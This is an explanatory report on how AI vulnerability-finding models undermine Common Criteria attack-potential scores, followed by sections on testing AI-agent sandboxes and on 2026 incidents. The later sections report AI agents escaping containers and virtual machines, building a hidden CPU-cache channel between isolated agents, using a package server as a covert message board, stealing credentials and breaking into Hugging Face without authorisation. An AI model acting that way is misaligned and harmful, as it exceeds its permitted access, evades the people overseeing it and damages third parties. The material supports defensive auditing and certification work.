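VulnCheck counted 442 flaws with CVE numbers that Anthropic's models had found, and has so far found known attacks using only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number of attacks would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of giving defenders early access to the model.

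How long that head start lasts depends on how quickly similar models become available to everyone. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the developer jyn (2026) argues that it is nearly over. A smaller version of GLM 5.3, released in late August, runs on hardware costing about $5,000 to $15,000, and others have already published a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. This doesn't make it as capable as Mythos Preview, but attackers may not always need an equal model, because published fixes let attackers with a weaker model benefit from what a stronger one has found.

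Defenders can also overestimate what their own search has achieved. Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD found nothing worse than a crash bug, but by June OpenAI's models had found a 23-year-old memory error in the OpenBSD kernel that could let an ordinary user, or an AI agent running on the machine, gain root access.

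## How Common Criteria rates attackers and what AI does to the ratings

Most security records do not show how strong the attackers were or how hard they tried. Certificates issued under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, are an exception. An independent laboratory tests a product, such as a smartcard, printer or network device, against an assumed attacker of a stated strength. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The certificate's value depends on how closely the assumed attacker resembles real ones.

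### How a laboratory scores an attack

The standard has five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Higher levels generally assume a stronger attacker and require a more thorough search. At AVA_VAN.2, evaluators look for flaws without a fixed plan. At AVA_VAN.3, they concentrate on the parts of the product that worry them. At the two highest levels, they work through the design evidence methodically.

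Attack potential is the score for the effort, skill and resources that an attack requires. The laboratory adds up points for five factors, which Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the standard's evaluation methodology, sets out as follows:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; up to two, three, four, five and six months 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17; longer 19 |
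| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. Knowledge of the product covers information such as design documents, which the developer may share only under a confidentiality agreement or restrict to a few employees. The window of opportunity reflects how long an attacker needs access and, for hardware, how many copies of the product the attack uses up. If no attacker could get enough access, the laboratory treats the attack as impossible and gives it no score.

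The total decides which levels the product fails:

| Score of a successful attack | Attack potential | Levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

A product fails if a single low-scoring attack succeeds, however many difficult ones it resists. If an attacker could save time by using better equipment, the laboratory scores whichever combination of time and equipment gives the lower total. A certified product may still contain known flaws, as long as only attackers stronger than the assumed one could exploit them. The methodology acknowledges that the points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

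### From six months to one day

Suppose an expert needs nearly six months to find a flaw in a software product and build an attack. The source code is public, and the expert can download a copy, test it freely and use an ordinary computer. The attack scores 17 points for time, 6 for expertise and nothing for the other factors. The total of 23 is in the High band, so the product fails AVA_VAN.5 but can still meet AVA_VAN.4.

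If a layman with a publicly available model could do the same work in a day, the attack would score 0, and the product would fail all five levels even though its code had not changed. In one of the methodology's worked examples, a layman guesses another user's four-digit pass number in about 42 hours. That attack scores 1, which makes it harder on this scale than the attack with the model.

The known cases nearly match this example. OpenAI's agents triggered 1,724 Linux flaws within 30 hours, but skilled engineers had first built the system that ran the agents. If that preparation took six months and counted towards each attack, the rating would regain all 17 points for time.

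The special rules for smartcards deal with a similar problem. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers cases in which evaluators have to invent a new type of attack. The time they spend inventing it counts toward the attack's rating only until a date that the certification body sets. After that, evaluators score the technique as something attackers already have. The same approach would suit AI search systems, which cost far less to reuse than to build.

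### Whether a model is equipment or expertise

The methodology was written for people using tools, and an AI model resembles both a person and a tool. The methodology describes standard equipment as readily available and gives internet downloads as an example, so a model that anyone can download or rent should count as standard. Specialised equipment includes hundreds of linked PCs, which resembles a large search with many agents. Bespoke equipment includes very sophisticated software and anything so specialised that its maker controls who gets it. A restricted model such as Mythos Preview fits that description well.

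A model can arguably also be treated as expertise. ENISA's smartcard rules distinguish experts, who can invent new attacks and adapt complex ones, from proficient attackers, who can only adjust settings as a manual describes. A model that adapts an attack to an unfamiliar program supplies what these rules call expert ability.

The choice changes the score of a one-day attack on public code, but usually not its band:

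| Who attacks, and how the laboratory counts the model | Expertise | Equipment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layman, public model as standard equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layman, large search as specialised equipment | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Layman, model as an expert | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Layman, restricted model as bespoke equipment | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Human expert, restricted model as bespoke equipment | 6 | 7 | 13 |

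Only the last combination scores above the Basic band, and the product would still fail AVA_VAN.3. Even with the maximum points for both expertise and equipment, a one-day attack of this kind scores 17, which is below the High band. Losing the points for time matters much more than how the laboratory classifies the model.

Counting the model as equipment seems better, because the points are meant to reflect how hard something is to get. Under the methodology, an attacker already needs less expertise once others have released free, easy-to-use attack tools. Oddly, though, an attack that scores 7 while a model is restricted would score 0 on the day its developer released the model to everyone.

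Rating an AI search by its cost would also give conflicting results. According to *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), the smartcard rules treat equipment costing less than €10,000 as standard and equipment costing more than €200,000 as bespoke. OpenAI's search of Linux would count as bespoke based on its total cost of about $1.2 million, but as standard based on its average cost per root exploit.

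### Which factors assume human limits

Time and expertise are the factors that depend most on human limits, because an expert can do only so much in a month and experts are scarce. The methodology counts elapsed time, not total labour, so a thousand agents working in parallel for a day count as one day.

Secret information is a less certain obstacle. A developer can keep source code confidential, but Mythos Preview built Windows exploits without it. If a model can work out what it needs from the compiled program, the attack no longer requires sensitive knowledge, and its rating falls by up to 7 points.

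AI does much less to reduce the points for physical access and rare laboratory equipment. Suppose an attack on a smartcard chip takes the same expert and the same six months as the software example, but also uses up 100 chips (10 points) and needs specially built equipment (7 points). The attack scores 40 points. If a model removed every point for time and expertise, 17 would remain, and the chip could still meet AVA_VAN.3. Even this overstates the model's effect, because someone still has to prepare and test the chips.

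Faster searching also affects ratings less under the smartcard rules. These rules score an attack once for the person who discovers it and once for another attacker who repeats it from instructions, then add the two scores. The time spent on discovery normally adds at most 5 points, or 6 in exceptional cases, compared with 19 in the general table. The time spent repeating the attack on another card can add 8 points, or 10 in exceptional cases, and much of that time goes on physical work.

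A faster attack can still defeat a defence that depends on a short window of opportunity. The methodology gives the example of an attack that takes two weeks against a key that changes every week, which the laboratory rates as impossible. If a model cut the time to three days, the attack would become possible, and the points for the other factors might be too few for the product to keep its certificate.

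Pure software has few of these protections. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices. The group uses the smartcard rules, and O'Donoghue lists several reasons why they fit software badly:

- The number of samples matters when a physical attack destroys chips, but hardly at all when the attack is remote.
- Smartcards often share secret keys, so one broken card can endanger many others. A connected device usually has its own key, and the disaster there is an attack that works on many devices at once.
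- The rules do not really consider attacks that combine several flaws. In an attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone processor, each of four flaws earned only 6 to 8 points for discovery when scored alone.

The group is preparing a new way to rate software attacks. Its outline has three levels of resistance, and the highest covers flaws that require a deep understanding of how the product works. The group expects that understanding to take high expertise and significant time. The Linux flaw Copy Fail required that kind of understanding, yet a language model helped find it in about an hour.

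### How laboratories fell behind before AI

Laboratories' scores were questionable long before language models. In the conference talk *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) argued that the scores did not match attacks "in the street". He said laboratories had limited resources and varying expertise, while attackers were experts with effectively unlimited resources. New techniques also appeared in public before laboratories had learned them. One of his examples was the buffer overflow, a common memory error, which attackers learned to exploit even on Linux systems with address randomisation and stack canaries.

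Ruiz Gualda objected in particular to the methodology's rule that evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 need not know specific conference papers or detailed university theses. An attacker can read these as easily as anyone else. The 2022 edition still contains the rule, although evaluators at the three higher levels are expected to search such work.

He thought laboratories did better with products for restricted environments, where an outsider would struggle to get a copy or learn how the product works. They found it hard to compete on products that anyone can obtain. AI widens this gap for public software, because an attacker can now also pay for a model that supplies much of the skill.

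Laboratories may also have no list of the flaws that AI has brought within attackers' reach. Under *Scheme Note 22* (2022) from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, evaluators need not test whether flaws beyond the assumed attacker's ability are exploitable. They report some of the flaws they notice but judge too difficult for that attacker to exploit. Another version of the note, from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that hosts the body, requires them to report only flaws in the next band above that attacker's, because evaluators typically will not recognise the most difficult ones.

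Limiting the search in this way made sense when a flaw that took an expert six months to exploit stayed that difficult. If AI cuts that to a day, a product with an AVA_VAN.2 certificate may contain many such flaws that nobody looked for. Rechecking the old report would not reveal them, so the laboratory would have to search the product again.

### How European certificates change when attacks improve

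EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) assigns the assurance level "substantial" to certificates at AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and "high" to those at AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5.

"High" therefore covers very different degrees of resistance. A product at AVA_VAN.3 may contain a known flaw that one expert could exploit in three months with public information and ordinary equipment, because that attack scores 16. The mark on a certified product also shows its AVA_VAN level, so buyers can see the difference if they know what the number means.

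The scheme largely reserves AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 for smartcards, hardware in protective boxes and a few other categories, such as devices that create electronic signatures. Other products can reach those levels only in exceptional cases, so an ordinary operating system or virtual machine monitor would normally get no higher than AVA_VAN.3. Most of the products with the highest ratings therefore have physical defences, which AI does least to weaken.

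A certificate lasts up to five years, or longer with special approval. A holder who learns of a possible flaw in the product must analyse its effects and, where applicable, recalculate the attack potential. If the assumed attacker could now exploit the flaw, the holder must propose a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no remedy exists, the body withdraws the certificate.

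National authorities also have to monitor whether certificates still give the promised assurance as threats change. Each year they check at least 4 percent of certificates, which they choose according to risk. If they chose 4 percent at random each year, a certificate would have about an 18 percent chance of being checked during five years.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the scheme in December 2025 and addressed improving attackers more directly. Its explanatory text, which the Norwegian site Europalov reproduces, says that a change in threats can require a new assessment even if the product has not changed. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on assurance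 continuity* (2025) give examples of when laboratories must repeat earlier work after a change to a product or its environment.

These procedures work better for a newly reported flaw in one product than for a new AI model that makes thousands of products easier to attack. ENISA's smartcard document estimates that testing a new chip takes one person about three months. Laboratories could not repeat that for every certified product each time a better model appeared, unless models also did much of the testing.

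### Whether certification bodies have changed their rules

Certification bodies are discussing AI, but the main scoring documents have not visibly changed because of it. ISO/IEC published a new edition of the methodology, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in May 2026. Its foreword lists revised terminology and evaluation tasks as the main technical changes and does not mention AI. Combitech, a testing laboratory, still lists 2026 projects under the 2022 edition in its *Current certifications*. National bodies can interpret the standard for their own laboratories, so practice may have changed in some countries without a change to the common text.

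Discussion of AI is ahead of the rules. O'Donoghue's May 2026 presentation includes "Agentic AI (new topic)" among the factors that affect how long an attack takes. At the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome that autumn, an officer of Italy's cybersecurity agency gave a talk on whether it still makes sense to certify products in the same way (ICCC, *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, 2026). The description of a panel there, ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, lists the calculation of attack potential among the things AI is reshaping and mentions two international standards in preparation.

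Laboratories may not need new rules to give lower scores. Under the methodology, they are already supposed to consider the easiest realistic way to carry out an attack. For products assembled from separately certified parts, evaluators are also supposed to re-examine an old public flaw if new technology has made it much easier to exploit. AI fits that description as currently worded.

Laboratories need evidence of how long an attack takes with a current model, and the best way to get it is to attempt an attack with one. The panel's organisers mention data protection, unreliable AI analysis and the possible loss of evaluators' skills as problems with using AI. Data protection is particularly difficult for a laboratory that holds a developer's confidential source code, because it would have to send the code to an outside AI company. The laboratory could run a model on its own machines instead,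 but the strongest models are generally not available that way.

### What ENISA is testing

On 10 September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model than Mythos Preview, and was testing it alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It got access to Mythos 5 more than three months after Anthropic agreed in principle in June.

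The public knows little about what ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 cover. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the agency is testing how well the model finds vulnerabilities, and that it does not yet have access to a newer version, 5.1. The Next Web points out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received, which matters because safeguards can make a model look weaker than it is.

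The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has disclosed more about its tests. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested them on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. A laboratory could use these details to judge how much expertise a model replaces, although attacking a company network differs from finding flaws in a single certified product.

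The Commission's announcement did not link ENISA's tests to EUCC certificates. The tests could affect certificates if ENISA found flaws in certified products and told the holders, who would then have to recalculate the attack potential. ENISA also publishes the scheme's technical documents, so its results could inform a future revision of the points.

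## Using frontier models to test the layers that confine AI agents

Operators who confine AI agents can test their own sandboxes without waiting for new certification rules, by having a current model try to escape. Several groups did this in 2026, and the results depended heavily on how much of the host's software the agent could reach.

### How much code each layer exposes

Every isolation layer has to give the agent's programs some access to the physical computer, and the agent can attack the code that handles that access. The Stack reports that Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, compared the main options in a talk on 1 July and preferred microVMs. To escape a microVM, an agent that has taken over its guest kernel still has to attack the monitor, the simulated devices or the hypervisor (the part of the host that runs virtual machines, which is KVM on Linux). Bhardwaj said that this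 makes an escape much harder, though still possible.

| Layer | Code the agent can attack | What would undo the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, through hundreds of system calls | One exploitable flaw in that kernel |
| gVisor | gVisor's own handling of system calls, then a small part of the host's kernel | Usually a flaw in gVisor and another in the kernel |
| Full virtual machine | KVM, a large monitor such as QEMU, and the libraries QEMU loads | Flaws in KVM, QEMU or a library |
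| MicroVM | KVM and a small monitor with few simulated devices | Flaws in KVM or the monitor |
| Network proxy | The proxy, its libraries and every service it lets the agent contact | A flaw in any of these that has a route to the internet |

Full virtual machines and microVMs differ mainly in the size of the monitor. Both normally rely on KVM, though, and a small monitor does little to protect against a flaw in KVM.

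The last row depends most on the operator's choices. Each service that the proxy permits adds code that an agent can attack without first escaping its container or virtual machine. OpenAI's agents got out this way in July 2026, through the internal package server.

### Containers with known weaknesses

The most systematic published test covers containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which a model starts inside a container and has to read a file outside it. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

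The researchers deliberately put a known weakness in every task. Four of the weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the container software or its settings, and six are in the kernel. The researchers tell the model to escape, but not which weakness to use.

Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their attempts. They did well on weaknesses that a specialist could exploit within half an hour, such as a container with too many privileges. At the middle level of difficulty, they succeeded in 40 percent of attempts. No model solved a task at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

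Within two months of publication, the researchers tested newer models with 40 times as many tokens, and Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed in 14 of 90 attempts, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the model's own exploit had crashed it. Some of the improvement probably came from the larger token budget, so the two rounds do not show how much was due to the models alone.

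The weaknesses in these tests were planted, so the scores don't show whether a model could escape a container with sound settings and an updated kernel. But people do make these mistakes, especially in hastily built test setups, and they can no longer expect a model to miss them. Even an updated kernel may not be enough, given the hundreds of root exploits that OpenAI's agents wrote for Linux in October. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the agent doesn't need.

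The models also found four routes to the file that the researchers had not intended. Two used a default login to the surrounding virtual machine rather than the weakness under test. The researchers closed these routes and read the records of successful runs to check how each model had got out.

### Virtual machines that failed and one that held

SandboxEscapeBench excludes escapes from virtual machines. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a smaller, less formal test of them. The tester asked GPT-5.6 Cyber to break out of an ordinary QEMU and KVM virtual machine on a Linux computer and read a file on the host. The tester counts three escapes, and tried to close the gap after each of the first two:

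- After about an hour, the model tried an exploit for a recently published kernel flaw and locked up the host. The tester is sure that it would have worked with some revision, but the model did not actually get out.
- Once the tester had updated the kernel, the model escaped through two flaws in libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines network access. Developers already knew about both, but the tester's older version of Debian Linux still contained them.
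- The tester then built the latest QEMU and libslirp with as few features as possible. The model worked for about 12 hours and escaped with three zero-days and one kernel flaw whose fix had not reached Debian.

The third result is the most worrying because updating everything would have removed only one of the four flaws. That might have stopped this attack, at least until the model found a replacement for that flaw.

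The test was also easier than a real escape in some ways. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine, so it kept its work when the virtual machine crashed and could see details of the host that a confined agent would have to discover. The tester also restarted the computer whenever it locked up. In a real sandbox, locking up the host would have stopped the agent too, and probably alerted somebody.

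Some defences worked. The model found a memory error in QEMU's display code but could not use it, because the virtual machine had no display. It also tried to go through the host's printing service, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can access, blocked access to the file it needed.

The same model also failed to escape Firecracker, although it locked up the host through kernel flaws that developers had already fixed in the newest Linux code. The failure is good evidence that a small monitor is a harder target, but the tester thinks the model might have succeeded with more time. The lockup still matters to an operator because it lets one guest stop every other guest on the host.

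Searches of source code have also found flaws in monitors. One is the memory error that Mythos Preview found in a memory-safe monitor. It let a hostile guest write outside the permitted memory in the monitor's process on the host. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could easily use it to crash the host and might combine it with other flaws. This one model failed to use the flaw to take over the host, which would be a more serious breach than disturbing it. Because nobody had fixed the flaw yet, the researchers published only a cryptographic fingerprint of their evidence, which outsiders can later compare with the full document.

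The virtual machine escape that Calif found in FreeBSD went through bhyve, the system's own virtual machine software. FreeBSD's developers told the company's auditors where to look, which is help that many audits don't get. The flaw was in the kernel, so a smaller monitor program would probably not have prevented this escape.

### Turning a test into an audit

A single escape attempt soon goes out of date, because operators keep changing their software. An audit that they can repeat has roughly these steps:

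1. **State a guarantee that a test could break.** "The sandbox is secure" is too vague, but "no program in the guest can read a file on the host" will do.
2. **Give the auditing model what it needs.** That includes the source code, the settings and a disposable copy of the environment.
3. **Let it try to break the guarantee.** A secret in a file outside the sandbox makes success easy to check automatically.
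4. **Verify every success.** The auditors repeat it on a fresh copy and trace the route, in case the model used a shortcut that exists only in the test.
5. **Fix the cause.** They also look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.
6. **Repeat after each change.** Updates, new features and new permitted services all count as changes.

Auditors can reasonably give the auditing model the source code even though the confined agent might not have it, because much of this software is public and a confined agent may have far longer to search than the auditors do. Hints can also help. When Marchand and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness to exploit, its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, though GPT-5 gained little. Auditors could therefore give some auditing agents a list of past flaws and let others work without one, in case the list narrows the search too much.

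The copy of the sandbox needs its own outer barrier, because the model escapes the sandbox if the test succeeds. Marchand and colleagues ran each container inside a virtual machine for this reason. An audit of virtual machines needs a stronger barrier, such as a separate computer with no valuable data and no connection to other systems.

The display flaw in QEMU was harmless on the tester's machine, but a change as small as switching on a display to watch the agent would have exposed it. Calif gave FreeBSD's developers the written instructions its model used to find some of the flaws, so they can search again without outside help.

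A test of the whole sandbox can also leave its outer layers untested. If the virtual machine stops every agent, none of them attacks the network filter behind it, and the filter's weaknesses stay hidden until somebody breaks out of the virtual machine. Testers can fix this by starting some agents with control of the guest kernel or even the host, and seeing what stops them next.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes network controls designed so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not, by itself, give access to the internet. The company said it was also investing in automated tests in which its models continuously attack these boundaries.

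### OpenAI's campaign against its own sandboxes

That autumn OpenAI ran a much larger audit, which it described in October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Teams of its strongest models tried to reach the internet, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between isolated environments. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that the audit used hundreds of billions of tokens. The longest runs on SandboxEscapeBench could have used at most 9 billion tokens per model.

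In several experiments, agents combined flaws to escape from lightweight virtual machines and run code on the host. OpenAI had hardened these machines, so they were harder targets than the ordinary one in Trail of Bits' test. DIGIT does not name the virtual machine monitor, so the escapes don't contradict the earlier result with Firecracker, but they make it harder to rely on that result, which came from a test one person ran on one computer.

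OpenAI worked on fixes with the developers of three open-source projects: gVisor, Moby (the basis of Docker's container software), and Kata Containers (which runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine). The fixes benefit everyone who uses these projects, including those who can't afford an audit of this size.

The network results were arguably worse. Agents found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that gave the training systems a limited connection to the internet, including services for logging, measuring performance and managing logins, which few people would think of as part of a sandbox. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which the agent started with control of the host. The agent reached the internet indirectly, through an internal service that the firewall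 let it contact. If it had started inside the virtual machine, it might never have got far enough to find this route.

The campaign also found the critical flaw in Brotli, the compression library. The software that needed patches included Node.js and Envoy, a widely used network proxy. An operator who audits only a proxy's own code would miss a flaw like this, because it is in a library the proxy uses to decompress data.

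OpenAI also asked agents in separate microVMs to exchange secrets without using a network connection or a writable shared file. The agents succeeded by using the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same chip share. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* notes that researchers had already shown that such channels can work between virtual machines in the cloud. Repairing KVM or the monitor would not remove the shared cache. Operators could put the agents on separate computers, but they would lose much of the saving that makes microVMs attractive.

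This kind of channel is also less dangerous than an escape. It needs a cooperating agent at each end, and it gives neither agent access to the host or the internet. DIGIT reports that most of the channels OpenAI's agents found were slow and would be difficult to exploit. Such channels matter mainly when an operator relies on agents being unable to coordinate, for example when one agent checks another's work.

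OpenAI had told the agents to look for weaknesses and had given some of them source code and documentation. The campaign is therefore evidence of what determined agents with good information can do, but much weaker evidence of how often an agent would escape during ordinary work. OpenAI fixed flaws and tightened its network restrictions, and it now trains its frontier models without internet access.

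### What a failed attempt proves

One verified escape disproves a guarantee of confinement for the version and settings tested, however much help the model had. It doesn't show how many other escape routes exist, or how long an agent with less information would take to find this one.

The value of a failed attempt depends on the effort behind it. If the chance of escape is the same in every attempt, the calculation behind the rule of three gives these upper limits, with 95 percent confidence:

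| Failed attempts in a row | Chance of escape per attempt could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even the result in the last row may not be good enough for a large operator. If 1,000 agents each made one escape attempt with a 0.1 percent chance of success, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one escaped. The real risk is lower because most agents never try to escape, but companies that train models may run millions of sandboxes.

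The table also assumes that each test attempt is as long as the attempts the operator worries about. Marchand and colleagues found that success across all their tasks rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Success on a single flaw may not follow this pattern, because a model might miss the flaw in every short attempt and then find it regularly in longer ones. They therefore warn against ruling out a vulnerability because no attempt succeeded at a given budget.

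Crashes make failures harder to interpret. SandboxEscapeBench counts a crash as a failure, which is reasonable for predicting real outcomes because a crash ends the agent's work and attracts attention, but for an auditor a crash leaves the test unfinished. Mythos Preview's 14 failures are not evidence that the containers would have held if they had kept running, and neither are the crashes in Trail of Bits' test evidence that Firecracker would have held. Auditors should investigate each crash as a possible flaw, then repeat the attempt.

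A useful report of a failed audit would therefore give the model, the number and length of its attempts, the information it had, where it started, and how many attempts ended in a crash. Trail of Bits gives most of this for its QEMU test but does not say how long the model worked on Firecracker, so nobody can turn the Firecracker result into a limit like those in the table.

Auditors can also check the quality of a failed search by planting a flaw in the copy of the sandbox. If the model misses it, the search was too weak to support much confidence in the sandbox. If the model finds it, that is only limited evidence that the search was good enough, because the real flaws that remain may be much harder to find, as they probably were in the DARPA final.

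## What failed when AI agents left their test environments in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents got out of a test environment, or attacked real systems from inside one, when nobody had asked them to. The incidents differ in what gave way:

| What gave way | Main case | What would have closed the route |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw nobody knew about | OpenAI's package server, July | Another barrier behind the server |
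| A published flaw without its patch | The Linux kernel on an OpenAI machine, 19 July | Installing the patch |
| A wrong setting | Irregular's tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models | Checking the connection beforehand |
| A channel left open on purpose | AISI's test, July | Limiting which sites agents could contact |

Only a previously unknown flaw counts against a security record, because earlier searchers could have found it and did not. The other failures can happen even when software has no undiscovered flaws. They are ordinary lapses by the people running a test, and a capable, persistent agent finds them sooner.

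### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI used Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym tasks to measure how well its models could attack software, to help it decide which safeguards they needed. GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release were both involved in the incident that followed, and the research model did most of the damage.

The agents had no direct internet access. They could install software packages only through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran inside its own network. The server could contact the internet to fetch packages, so anyone who could misuse it had a way to reach the internet.

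The server had failed before July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training reached the internet through a flaw in the server on 26 May. On 26 June others used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the route to administrator rights and resumed its security tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

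| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 9 July | Two agents take control of the virtual machines around their containers |
| 10 July | An agent finds working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
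| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal systems. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

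### How far Artifactory's record failed

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that the flaws that let the agents out in July were previously unknown. ToolsLib (2026) cites a count of eight CVE entries in the repaired version that credit OpenAI's findings.

On 9 July, after taking over its virtual machine, one agent tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it. It then got out through the package server, which those controls allowed it to use.

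The incident is also limited as evidence because Artifactory is meant to store and deliver packages, whereas network controls are meant to keep traffic in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that Artifactory was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Years of good service as a package store were therefore weak evidence that it could confine hostile programs. Kernels and virtual machine monitors have faced hostile programs for much longer, and OpenAI does not report that any agent broke through a virtual machine monitor in July.

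OpenAI concluded from the incident that models can find new ways into real systems without the source code. This weakens the argument, made by critics of the worry about security records, that a confined agent searches under worse conditions than a tester.

But these agents helped one another a great deal, using the package server as a message board even though they were supposed to work separately. METR counted about 1,200 agents there. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events used 3 million GPU hours, or about 340 years on a single GPU. A single agent on an ordinary budget might have found nothing, but a company that trains models runs large numbers of agents all the time, so it has to plan for a search of this size.

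OpenAI's choices made the escape easier. Many workloads shared one set of credentials for the server, which let agents leave each other notes in May without exploiting any flaw. According to ToolsLib's summary of JFrog's release notes, the chained flaws could become critical when the Anonymous Access setting is on. It is off by default, and JFrog does not recommend it for production. OpenAI's timeline includes agents using parts of the server without logging in, so the setting was probably on.

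Staff also had earlier chances to intervene. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the July crash did not know how much the agents were communicating.

JFrog writes that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, and argues that the speed of repair now matters most. But agents first tried to break through the server about eight weeks before the crash, and fast repair doesn't help until somebody notices the attack.

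### The published kernel flaw

On 19 July, agents adapted a published exploit for a Linux kernel flaw, escaped one of the package server's containers and took full control of the host machine. From there they could reach other parts of OpenAI's network. This was separate from the Hugging Face attack, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* notes.

The flaw had been public for 15 days. NVD's *CVE-2026-53362 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives 4 July as the publication date and links to patches. UW–Madison told its users that most affected Linux distributions already had a fix. CERT-EU estimates that businesses typically take at least a month to install updates, so OpenAI was not unusually slow. But that pace is adequate against attackers who need time to notice a new flaw and make an exploit work on a particular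 machine, and the agents could do both themselves.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommended patching the flaw by 30 August, six weeks after the agents had used it. SecurityWeek knew of no other reports of attacks using the flaw.

This case shows that a security record applies to a particular version of a program. An updated kernel would have withstood this exploit, but years of testing did not protect a machine without the patch. The case is not evidence about undiscovered flaws in Linux.

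It also shows how little time people have to respond. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. Agents then used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool itself, and exploited the kernel flaw almost four hours after the alert. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. That is not slow for a Sunday, but it gave the agents time to go much further.

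### Wrong settings in Irregular's tests

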